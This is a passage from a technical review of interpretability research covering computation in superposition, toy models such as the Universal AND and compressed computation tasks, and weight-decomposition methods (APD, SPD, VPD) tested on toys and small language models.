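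The early researchers also considered related features. Some of the 2022 toy models had correlated features, and when dimensions were very scarce, training merged them into one direction, much like Cammarata's broad car neuron. Sharkey and colleagues included correlations in their data and warned that real features might not have a single direction. Still, assuming that features are one-dimensional has caused problems. For example, language models represent numbers on a helix, and an SAE can only approximate this curve with many separate latents, none of which represents the whole.

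Of the three assumptions, independence probably caused the most problems, since absorption and hedging both come from features that occur together. But using toy models did not require researchers to measure success by reconstruction. In 2022, before anyone had trained an SAE on a large language model, Sharkey's team had shown that an SAE could reconstruct its data well and still have the wrong features.

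## Computation in superposition: from an experiment to a theory

The 2022 storage model computes almost nothing, because it is trained to reproduce its input. Sparse autoencoders are used to find the features a layer holds, not to explain how the layer produced them. But a language model has to derive new features from old ones, for instance when a first name and a surname together identify an athlete. Deriving such a feature takes a nonlinear function, and a layer has only one ReLU per neuron. If features can share neurons for computation as they share dimensions for storage, a layer can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Researchers call this computation in superposition.

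### Absolute values with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in the same paper as the storage model. The input is a list of numbers, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise falls anywhere between −1 and 1. The network should output the absolute value of every number, using one hidden layer:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Computing the absolute value of x takes two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose sum is the output. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this arrangement.

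The main experiment trained a network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, which is enough for 20 features if each has its own pair. The importance of the i-th feature was 0.8^i, which falls to about 0.01 by the twentieth. When the features were dense, the network used each neuron for a single feature. As they became sparser, it began to use neurons for several features, and it computed approximate absolute values for more features than separate pairs would have allowed.

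At intermediate levels of sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for a few others. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its primary feature, and its weaker ones come from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues noted that many neurons in language models similarly seem to have one meaning until somebody examines their weaker activations.

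They also worked out how one of the networks shared its neurons among features, a pattern they called asymmetric superposition. Suppose a single neuron serves feature a when a is positive and feature b when b is negative. The table compares two ways of choosing its weights.

| | Equal weights | Asymmetric weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights for a and b | 1 and −1 | 2 and −½ |
| Output weights for a and b | 1 and 1 | ½ and 2 |
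| Outputs for a and b when only a is active, at 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 4 |
| Outputs for a and b when only b is active, at −1 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 |

With equal weights, each feature causes an error of 1 in the other's output. With asymmetric weights, b causes little error in the output for a, but a causes an error of 4 in the output for b. Another neuron corrects this large error. It is active when a is positive and has a strongly negative weight to the output for b. The total for b then falls below zero, so the final ReLU outputs 0, which is correct when b is inactive. The output for b can still be wrong when both features are active, but sparse features are seldom active together.

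Elhage and colleagues could not say how much extra computation superposition had made possible. They could not measure it by comparing losses, because superposition appeared only when they made the features sparser, and a list that is mostly zeros is easier to get right whatever the network does. Later researchers have dealt with this by comparing a network with the best one that doesn't share neurons, at the same sparsity. The experiment was also limited because each output depended on only one feature. Every feature had its own place in the input and the output, so the network never had to work with features that were already in superposition.

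### Every pair at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) chose a task, which they call the Universal AND, where the gain from superposition is easy to count. The input has m features, each either 0 or 1, and at most s are active. For every pair of features, the network must compute the logical AND, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise.

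A single neuron can compute the AND of two binary features as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. But computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

The alternative is to connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, still with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. Its activation is then the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or 0 if none are active. A neuron with 50 inputs responds to any of 1,225 pairs, and its activation alone doesn't show which pair caused it. But several other neurons also receive both inputs in that pair, and their other inputs differ. Averaging the activations of all the neurons that receive both inputs gives a good estimate of the pair's AND.

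Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron receives each feature with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons then receive both features in any given pair. If features 1, 2 and 3 are active, the expected averages are as follows.

| Pair | Correct answer | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (both active) | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 and 4 (one active) | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 5 (neither active) | 0 | 0.007 |

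The errors come from active features outside the pair. A neuron that receives 1 and 4 should output 0 because feature 4 is inactive, but it outputs 1 if its subset also includes feature 2 or feature 3, each of which has a 5 per cent chance of being included. For the pair 4 and 5, a neuron's output is wrong only if its subset includes at least two of the three active features, which is much rarer. In this example, 10,000 neurons compute what would otherwise take half a million, with small errors.

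These are averages, and some pairs will have fewer neurons than others. Hänni and colleagues wanted a guarantee that every AND is accurate to within a small error ε, outside a negligible probability of failure. Their proof uses a connection probability of log² m/√d, where d is the number of neurons, so that about log⁴ m neurons receive both members of each pair. The error then shrinks roughly as 1/√d, and the required number of neurons is on the order of

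d = log⁸ m / ε².

The number of pairs grows as m², whereas this formula grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. Such results describe what happens as m becomes very large. For a thousand features, log⁸ m (using natural logarithms) is about five million, ten times the number of pairs. The formula therefore guarantees no saving at that size, though a less conservative design may achieve one.

Elhage and colleagues had judged their networks by average error after a ReLU, but in a deeper network the next layer has to use the results. Hänni and colleagues show that it isn't enough for a feature to be linearly separable, meaning that along some direction, its value is always at least slightly higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. If the gap is tiny, the next layer may be unable to combine that feature with another. The stricter standard, which requires every value to lie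 within ε of 0 or 1, makes further computation possible.

The layer needs more neurons when the input features are themselves in superposition, roughly √m ignoring logarithmic factors, because the features already interfere with each other. In a deep network, the errors can also grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert "error correction" layers that push values back towards 0 and 1. With these, a network of width about m^(2/3) can carry out almost any sequence of logical operations on m features, provided few features are active at each step.

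They also proved that a layer can contain the ANDs without training. If it has enough neurons and its weights are random, the AND of every pair can be read off linearly. This is a problem for anyone who uses a linear probe to look for concepts in a language model, because the probe may find "A and B" in a layer even if the model never learned to compute that combination and no later layer uses it.

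### How many functions a network can hold

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits on this compression. A network that computes m′ chosen functions, such as the ANDs of m′ particular pairs, needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n such functions.

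The proof is a counting argument. Each way of choosing m′ pairs and assigning them to the outputs is a different task that needs different weights. The weights must therefore contain enough information to identify one of these tasks, which takes at least about m′ log m′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, n neurons in each and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of n² bits, so n² can't be much smaller than m′ log m′. Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that give wrong answers on a limited share of inputs.

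Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit, with about √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters. Hänni and colleagues had given each input its own random set of neurons, so that the AND of two inputs appears in the neurons their sets share. Adler and Shavit instead give each output its own random set and connect both of its inputs to every neuron in it. This works best for inputs that take part in only a few ANDs, so for inputs that take part in many, they assign sets by input instead. The basic version allows at most two active inputs. It can be extended to more, but the required width grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

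| What the network does | Neurons, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| Store m′ features without computing anything | log m′ |
| Compute m′ chosen ANDs: proven minimum | √(m′ log m′) |
| Compute m′ chosen ANDs: Adler and Shavit's construction | √m′ log m′ |
| Compute m′ chosen ANDs with one neuron each | m′ |

With every constant set to 1, these formulas give about 14, 3,700, 13,800 and 1,000,000 for a million ANDs. Computing in superposition saves a lot, but far less than storage in superposition does.

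Adler and Shavit's minimum is compatible with the result of Hänni and colleagues, whose single layer handles all m²/2 pairs with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log m. That layer is the same whichever pairs are needed. The pairs are chosen only in the read-off weights, which the neuron count leaves out, whereas Adler and Shavit require the network itself to contain the choice. Their bound is more relevant to a language model, because the later layers that read off the results have to fit inside the model too.

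*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) replaces logical operations with whole networks. It fits T small networks, which have n parameters each and do unrelated tasks, into one large network, with at most k of the small networks active at a time. The large network needs about k × T × n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The number of small networks that fit therefore grows with the large network's number of parameters, not its number of neurons.

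The method again relies on averaging. Each neuron of a small network corresponds to several neurons in the large network, and each of those belongs to many small networks. If two active small networks share a neuron, that neuron gives a wrong value, but most of the other copies are unaffected, so the average stays accurate. The small networks' inputs also interfere with each other because together they have more dimensions than the large network. As a result, an inactive small network receives a little of the input meant for the active ones.

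A correction followed in June 2025. The errors in the original design grew too fast from one layer to the next, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) gives a design without that fault. For small networks of width d inside a large one of width D, with z of them active, the maximum number is now about

T = D² / (z²d²),

again up to logarithmic factors. Suppose that D is 10,000, d is 10 and z is 10. If every small network had its own neurons, 1,000 would fit. The formula gives 10,000.

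The corrected analysis also shows that the largest errors arise when active networks leak into inactive ones. The inactive networks then produce small outputs, which leak back into the active networks in the next layer. The first layer has no such errors, so a toy model with only one layer of computation doesn't capture the main problem that a deep network would face.

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tests the corrected design by setting the weights of a network by hand. The small networks rotate points in a plane. The design works only when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. T can be as high as D/d without any sharing, so superposition helps only when the large network is more than about 250 times as wide as a small one. In the earlier example, where it is 1,000 times as wide, 4,000 small networks would fit instead of 1,000. Networks that run on a laptop have little room for this kind of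 superposition. A frontier language model is much wider, but nobody knows how wide its separate circuits are or how many are active at once.

Bushnaq and Mendel also conclude, very tentatively by their own account, that a network in their construction can't perform more distinct operations than it has parameters, even though a layer can have more features than dimensions. They call this "no superposition in parameter space". It suggests that researchers might separate a network's operations by splitting up its weights, which would avoid the overlap found in activations.

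### What training finds

These constructions all prove that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent might never find them, or might find something better. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the Universal AND task to see what they would learn. A typical network had 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons, followed by a linear read-off for every pair of inputs.

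In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, most weights are zero, but the trained networks had hardly any zeros. Each neuron used just two weight values, one positive and one negative, and contributed to every output. In a representative case, about three-quarters of the weights were 0.1 and the rest were −0.25, arranged in no visible pattern.

To see how this can work, take any two inputs and sort the neurons by the weights they have for them. Both weights can be positive (type A), only the first (B1), only the second (B2), or neither (C). With a bias of 0.05, and with all other inputs inactive, each type responds as follows:

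| Neuron type | Neither input active | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C minus B1 and B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the bottom row by 4 gives exactly the AND. Of 1,000 neurons, about 560 would be type A, 190 each types B1 and B2, and 60 type C. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, which the read-off reduces by averaging over each type. The same neurons can compute the AND of any other pair if they are sorted differently. They can also compute other logical functions if the four types are combined differently.

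Newgas estimates that the error variance is on the order of s²/d for the dense solution and s/(√d log² m) for the sparse one. With few active inputs and many neurons, the dense solution is more accurate because it averages over many more neurons, though each is noisier. Weight decay also favours it, since it penalises a few large weights more than many small ones. The networks spread each AND over the whole layer even when they had enough neurons to solve the task perfectly by giving each pair of inputs its own neuron.

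The comparison is less decisive than it looks. The estimate relies on approximations that Newgas did not prove, and it concerns typical errors, whereas Hänni and colleagues chose a sparse design because it let them prove a bound. At the size of the typical network, their formula gives a connection probability of 0.67, so their design wouldn't be sparse either. The read-off also matters, because it had ten million weights, against 100,000 in the layer before it. When Newgas froze that layer at random values and trained only the read-off, a similar pattern of read-off weights appeared, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. This agrees with the theorem that random layers already contain every AND. Newgas accepts that the result could be described in those terms, with features stored in random directions and a large read-off that can extract any logical function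 with some error.

A dense solution may also be possible only in shallow networks. One of the people behind *Circuits in Superposition 2* expects that in any design with several layers of computation, each circuit must use only a small fraction of the neurons, or the errors will grow too large. Newgas's networks had a single layer of ReLUs, so they don't test this.

Other training experiments have produced sparse codes. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained several small networks on logical tasks and could explain them completely from the signs of their weights. According to Adler and Shavit, these networks had learned the technique used in Adler and Shavit's own construction, which gives each output its own set of neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva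 and Heimersheim (2026) report that a variant of the compressed computation model, a toy network whose original version is disputed, has a code like the one in Hänni's construction.

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) found a Bloom filter in a network trained to name the members of a set. The network receives the sum of a few token vectors, at varying strengths, and should give those tokens equal probability and all others zero. The vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions. After training, each token activates a small, apparently random set of neurons. All the neurons in the input tokens' sets reach about the same activation level, and a token gets the highest score only if its whole set is active.

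A Bloom filter, a standard data structure in computer science, represents a set in the same way. It never misses a member, but it occasionally counts a non-member as a member because the actual members already use all of its positions. The trained network made the same kind of mistake. In rare cases it gave an extra token about the same probability as the correct ones, and in the example that Gibson examined, the other tokens had together activated every neuron in that token's set. The network has almost no error on most inputs and a large error on a few, whereas Hänni and colleagues looked for designs with a small error on nearly every input. The account of the mechanism is incomplete because Gibson can't yet explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal.

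A smaller experiment shows how easily a trained network can learn a different mechanism from the expected one. The task is to recognise eight famous athletes from a first name and a surname, and to reject mixed pairs such as Lionel Williams. Two researchers first built a solution by hand with six neurons. Each neuron computes ReLU(sum of its inputs − 1) and receives the first names and surnames of four athletes. Each athlete has a different combination of three neurons. A correct pair activates all three, while a mixed pair activates at most two, so a threshold of 2.5 at the output separates them. This is computation in superposition, and it scales well, since 64 athletes would need only 12 neurons.

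They then trained a network of the same size. A couple of its neurons worked this way, but the others formed pairs that assign each first name a number and the matching surname its negative. If Serena is +1 and Williams −1, while Lionel is +2 and Messi −2, then each correct name adds up to 0 and Lionel Williams adds up to 1. One neuron computes ReLU(sum) and the other ReLU(−sum), so one of them is active whenever the names don't match. Two neurons are enough for any number of athletes, provided no two athletes share a first name or surname.

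This trick uses no superposition, and it is more economical than the design that does. It works because the task has only one output. The sum is 0 for every athlete, so the two neurons don't encode which athlete it was, and a later layer couldn't use them to look up that person's sport. The trick doesn't work for the Universal AND task, which has a separate output for every pair. Whether a toy network computes in superposition therefore depends heavily on which outputs its designer chooses.

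### Evidence from language models

There is little direct evidence that language models compute in superposition. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and others, who found that language models represent some two-word phrases on small groups of neurons but not on any single neuron. Recognising a phrase is a kind of AND, and an AND computed on shared neurons would produce this pattern. But the pattern doesn't show that the neurons are shared, because a group of neurons can represent one phrase without also representing hundreds of others.

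There is also some evidence of error correction. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the activations of OpenAI's GPT-2 small lie on "plateaus", where a slight change in the activations barely affects the output. A network that cleans up interference between layers should behave like this. Hänni and colleagues call the evidence weak, and a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons.

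The theory also requires circuits to be off when they aren't needed, and a commenter on *Rotations in Superposition* points to a finding that fits this. Researchers found features in language models that indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing and control whether it looks up facts about them. In GPT-2 small, a single neuron in the first layer reportedly does the recognising. So a simple signal can switch a complicated circuit on or off, although this doesn't show that the circuit shares its neurons with others.

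Some findings limit how densely neurons can be shared. Tigges and colleagues could remove most of an open model's neuron activations with little effect on its loss. A circuit like Newgas's, in which every output depends on every neuron, would probably fail if most activations were removed, while a sparse code might still work. Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters, and presents the toy network only as a sign that such methods are feasible.

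To demonstrate computation in superposition in a language model, someone would have to list more nonlinear functions than a layer has neurons, show that the layer computes them, and show that later layers use the results. A probe isn't enough, because it can also read ANDs from a layer with random weights.

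## A disputed test model and the decomposition of weights

Bushnaq and Mendel tentatively concluded that a network can't perform more distinct operations than it has parameters. If so, its weights may be easier to take apart than its activations. Both were part of a team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that introduced a method for splitting a network's weights into parts and tested it on toy models (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*). In one of these toys, the compressed computation model, 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 functions, but later work showed that this interpretation was probably wrong.

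### Why split up the weights?

Braun and colleagues made two main criticisms of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE doesn't show how the weights turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. It also has no natural size, since a larger dictionary keeps producing finer latents. A transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, can describe a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix with more and more latents, each for a narrower kind of text. Its score keeps improving even though the layer does only one thing. If the layer's weights are instead split into parts that must add up to the original weights, extra parts bring no such gain.

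Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares studying only activations to trying to understand a program from the values of its variables, without looking at the source code.

The Apollo team called its method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights of a network as one long list θ and looks for parts P₁, P₂ and so on, each a list of the same length. The parts must meet three requirements:

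- **Faithful:** the parts add up to the original weights, θ = P₁ + P₂ + …
- **Minimal:** on any one input, the network needs as few of the parts as possible to produce its usual output.
- **Simple:** each part involves few layers and has low rank, which means that its matrices read from and write to few independent directions.

If any one of these requirements were dropped, the method could return a useless answer. Without simplicity, it could return the whole network as a single part, which is faithful and is enough for every input. Without minimality, it could return single weights, which are as simple as parts can be, but most inputs need a great many of them. Without faithfulness, it could return a collection of small new networks, each imitating one behaviour, which could be minimal and simple but reveal nothing about how the original works.

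In training, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the k most important parts and adjusts them until the output matches the original. Two further penalties push the parts to add up to θ and to have low rank.

Braun and colleagues first tried this on the 2022 storage model with five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, one for each feature. When only the third feature is active, only the third column matters, so the correct parts are five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros everywhere else. Standard matrix factorisations can't find them, because these methods give at most two parts for a matrix with two rows. APD found all five parts. Their columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11 per cent too short.

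The method also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and the researcher had to choose k in advance, although nobody knows the right k for a real model. Minor changes in the settings led to very different results on a network the team had built by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, and the team describes the published example as cherry-picked.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

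The compressed computation model was meant as a harder test. It has 100 inputs, each of which is zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise falls between −1 and 1. A fixed matrix W_E gives each input a random direction of length 1 in a 1,000-dimensional vector, called the residual stream. A single MLP layer with 50 ReLU neurons reads this vector and adds its own output to it. The network then reads off each answer along the direction that belongs to that input. In symbols, its output is

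W_Eᵀ (W_E x + W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x)),

and training adjusts only W_in and W_out. The target for each input is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The residual stream already carries xᵢ, which apparently leaves the neurons with nothing to do except compute 100 ReLU functions.

The obvious strategy is to give each of the 50 neurons one function and ignore the other 50 functions. When an ignored input is active, the squared error is ReLU(x)², which averages 1/6 for x between −1 and 1. The other half of the functions have no error, so the average loss per function is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network reached about 0.06. It also treated all inputs much alike, spreading each over several neurons. An input of 1 gave an output of about 1.6 instead of the correct 2. The network therefore seemed to be computing all 100 functions approximately.

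Braun and colleagues were unsure whether their model performed computation in superposition. Such computation should depend on sparsity, and they suspected that their model's solution depended on it less than expected. Their experiments on this were more complicated than they had thought, so they left the question open and used the separate term "compressed computation".

APD split the MLP into parts that each handled one input. To check these parts, the team removed half of them at random. The output hardly changed if the part for the active input remained, and became much worse if it had been removed.

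This check supports the decomposition, but it can't show that the network computes 100 functions. When only one input is active, the neurons receive signals only through that input's column of weights. The first weight matrix of any network that responds to all 100 inputs will therefore split neatly into 100 parts, whatever the network does with those inputs afterwards.

### How noise made the task easier

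Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues found the flaw and reported it in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), having first posted their results in 2025. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had also worked on the original model.

The problem lies in the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, but not exactly. Two of them typically overlap by about 0.03, so a little of each input leaks into the answers for the other 99. We can write this as

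W_Eᵀ W_E = I − M,

where I is the identity matrix and M, the mixing matrix, contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. The residual stream therefore delivers x − Mx and not x. Since the target is x + ReLU(x), the neurons have to supply

ReLU(x) + Mx.

Suppose only the first input is active, with a value of 1, and its direction overlaps with the second input's direction by 0.03. The residual stream gives 1 for the first answer and 0.03 for the second, while the targets are 2 and 0, so the neurons should add 1 to the first answer and −0.03 to the second. The network can learn to make such corrections because M never changes during training.

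Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's advantage came entirely from M, even though handling the leaks ought to make the task harder and ignoring them would add about 0.033 to the loss. They trained a simpler network with 50 neurons directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, so that they could vary M freely. With the original M, it reproduced the earlier results. With M = 0, its loss on sparse inputs never fell below the obvious strategy's 0.0833. A random matrix unrelated to any embedding also gave an advantage, and a random symmetric matrix matched the original results almost exactly.

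The advantage also depended on the amount of mixing. The loss fell steadily as the typical size of the entries in M rose from 0 to about 0.03, then rose again for larger entries.

The researchers tested whether noise merely helps training find a good solution that would then work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued its training on the clean task, and its loss went straight back to the level of the obvious strategy.

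The weights suggest how the network benefits. The eigenvectors of M are the directions in the input space that M stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales them. The neurons read from and wrote to directions mostly within the space spanned by the 50 eigenvectors with the highest eigenvalues, and the network barely used the other 50.

A rough calculation shows why this could help. ReLU(x) is the sum of a linear part, x/2, and a nonlinear part, |x|/2. In the clean task, every direction contributes equally to the linear part, so any 50 of the 100 directions cover half of it. With mixing, the linear part becomes x/2 + Mx, and directions with high eigenvalues contribute much more, so the best 50 cover nearly 90 per cent. The real network can't reach that figure because ReLU neurons can't copy directions perfectly, but mixing still lets it concentrate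 on the half of the directions that contribute most.

Bhagat and colleagues don't have a complete explanation either. They built a network by factorising M into two matrices, one with no negative entries. It beat the obvious strategy over a range of noise levels, but it had a higher loss and less sparse weights than the trained network.

Their results show that the low loss was not evidence of computation in superposition. The original network did share neurons among inputs, so the results don't show that every neuron had its own function. But the sharing gave no advantage on the ReLU functions themselves.

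Fairly simple checks could have revealed this earlier. The figure of 0.0833 applies to a task without leaks, and two lines of algebra show that the network had a different task. Training the same 50 neurons without the residual stream would have been a more direct check. Braun and colleagues varied the width of the residual stream and chose 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the baseline at that width, while narrower streams had too much interference. That choice happened to put the overlaps close to the noise level that helped the network most. A much wider stream would have been a useful test, because true computation in superposition should survive when the leaks shrink, whereas this advantage should fade.

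The original team had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Bhagat and colleagues tested each network at many sparsity levels and found two different solutions. Networks trained on sparse inputs learned a solution that exploits mixing, while those trained on dense inputs computed about half the functions accurately and added a constant to the other outputs. Each solution beat the baseline on the kind of input its network was trained on, so the original tests made it look as if one solution worked regardless of sparsity.

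### A loss that favours sharing

Lucius Bushnaq replied to the 2025 post that computation in superposition does many things with low precision, so a task that scores continuous outputs by their squared error is a poor way to produce it. He suggested that a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily might work better.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this with L⁴ loss, which raises each error to the fourth power instead of squaring it. Suppose a network can either get one function right and make an error of 1 on another, or make an error of 0.7 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, so the losses are nearly equal. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.48, so spreading the error across both functions gives a much lower loss.

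They also removed the residual stream, so the network had no mixing to exploit. The network still had 100 inputs and 50 neurons, with two inputs active on average. Under squared error it learned the obvious strategy of computing half the functions and ignoring the rest. Under L⁴ loss it computed all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across functions was 3 per cent of the average error, compared with 100 per cent under squared error. Every exponent above 2 that they tried gave the same kind of solution as L⁴.

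Each input in the L⁴ network has large positive weights to between five and seven neurons and slightly negative weights to the others, so each neuron is used by about a dozen inputs. Each answer is computed from roughly the same neurons that its input feeds into. When the researchers moved the activations produced by one input to another input's neurons, the network gave the second input's answer. They also built networks from hand-designed neuron assignments, with just three adjustable numbers, and the best had a loss only 12 per cent above the trained network's.

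This is much better evidence than the original model provided. The baseline suits the task, the network clearly beats it under the loss the network was trained on, and the mechanism accounts for most of the network's performance. The main limitation is that the outputs are approximate and systematically too small. Shrinking them limits leakage into inactive outputs, but whether the network is "computing 100 functions" then depends on how much error one accepts. The choice of loss matters just as much, since the same 50 neurons share their work under one loss and not under another. Language models are trained on neither loss, so the result shows what training can produce, but not how common it is in language models.

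### Testing parts by removing them

Meanwhile, three members of the Apollo team had replaced APD. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) kept the three requirements but made the parts smaller and changed how the method determines which parts an input needs. Each part, called a subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix that reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can still handle superposition. Larger mechanisms have to be assembled from several subcomponents afterwards.

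Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) trains a small network to predict an importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent on every input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent therefore keeps its full strength when g is 1 and can take any value from zero to full strength when g is 0. A penalty on g pushes the method to rely on as few subcomponents as possible.

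The randomness keeps SPD from treating subcomponents as unnecessary just because their effects cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removes all the supposedly unnecessary parts together would classify both as unnecessary. SPD will sooner or later scale one by 0.9 and the other by 0.2, which changes the output by 2.1. It must therefore count both as important or find a decomposition in which they don't cancel.

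On the storage models, APD tended to make parts too short, and SPD corrected this. The table compares the parts with the true columns of W. A perfect score is 1 for every entry.

| Storage model | Direction, APD | Direction, SPD | Length, APD | Length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

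Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of each storage model. The correct decomposition of the smaller model has five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix. SPD found these seven and shrank its spare subcomponents to almost nothing, while APD failed.

The two methods disagreed about the compressed computation model. Both split the input weights into 100 parts, but APD also split the output weights into about 100, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always active together and so formed a single large part. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right because it reproduces the neurons' contributions more accurately and fits a then-unpublished theory of computation in superposition. They attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k. But SPD's result is also sensitive to its penalty on importance.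 When the penalty was too high, SPD also divided the output weights into roughly one part per input, though with a worse reconstruction.

This disagreement exposes a weakness in the test. Both papers list compressed computation among the toys with known mechanisms, but the team admits that it was originally unsure of the correct answer for the output weights. Anyone can work out the right parts of the storage model from W, whereas the researchers had only an expectation for the compressed computation model, and part of it rested on a mistaken view of what the network was doing. If the network gains nothing from computation in superposition, a decomposition gets only weak support from fitting a theory of such computation.

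### From an induction toy to a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) tests SPD on a toy model for which theory gives a clearer prediction. Christensen and Smith trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with one head per layer, to complete sequences in which a special token appears once at a random position and again at the end. The network must predict the token that followed the special token the first time, which is what an induction head does.

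They first had to change how SPD predicts importance, because the importance of a word can depend on the words around it. The improved method found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and one in the first layer's value matrix. These subcomponents were active where the two-step mechanism requires them. The second layer's value matrix needed 11 subcomponents, probably because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens.

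This matches the expected circuit well but not perfectly. The decomposed network's attention was almost identical to the original's in the second layer but noticeably less similar in the first. Christensen and Smith note that the ground truth is hard to establish even for a small toy transformer. Most of their evidence that the parts are faithful comes from removing them.

They also applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, about which sports Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the sentence about the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

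Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq had by then moved to Goodfire, where they decomposed the attention and MLP weights of a small language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) call the new version adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Randomly chosen strengths rarely produce the most damaging combination, so VPD also uses an optimisation procedure to search for it, adjusting the strengths of the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents to do as much damage as possible. Training must find subcomponents that withstand this.

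The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The team allowed for up to 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. They left out the embedding and unembedding, which hold more than half of the parameters. The decomposition used only about 10,000 subcomponents, and on average 205 of them mattered at any position in a text. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to opening brackets or to forms of the verb "to be". Those in attention layers usually spread over several heads, which may help explain why researchers have struggled to understand some attention layers one head at a time.

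Doubling or quadrupling the number of available subcomponents did not increase the number in use, whereas larger transcoders on the same model kept splitting their latents. This supports the original argument for decomposing weights, and it is the toy-model result that carried over most clearly.

The next table gives the loss when the model runs on its subcomponents. The last column gives the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

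| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each subcomponent at the strength of its predicted importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The search for harmful combinations was a tougher test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* measures the damage by the divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's, which is zero if they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents can severely distort the model's output if someone chooses their strengths carefully. The team argues that a good decomposition needn't withstand every possible attack, but it doesn't know exactly how much resistance to require.

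The stricter test is still worth having because it can expose gaps in an explanation that looks complete, as one example shows. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Without searching for harmful combinations, the researchers could reduce the explanation to six subcomponents. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and others indicate that a pronoun may follow "lost". These six alone raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, but when the search could adjust all the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. Many more subcomponents took part in the model's own computation. An explanation that withstood the search much better needed 150, and the team didn't try to understand all of them.

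VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. That advantage disappeared when the team trained and tested both methods on matched objectives, although VPD was more robust to being tested on an objective other than its own. Its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders.

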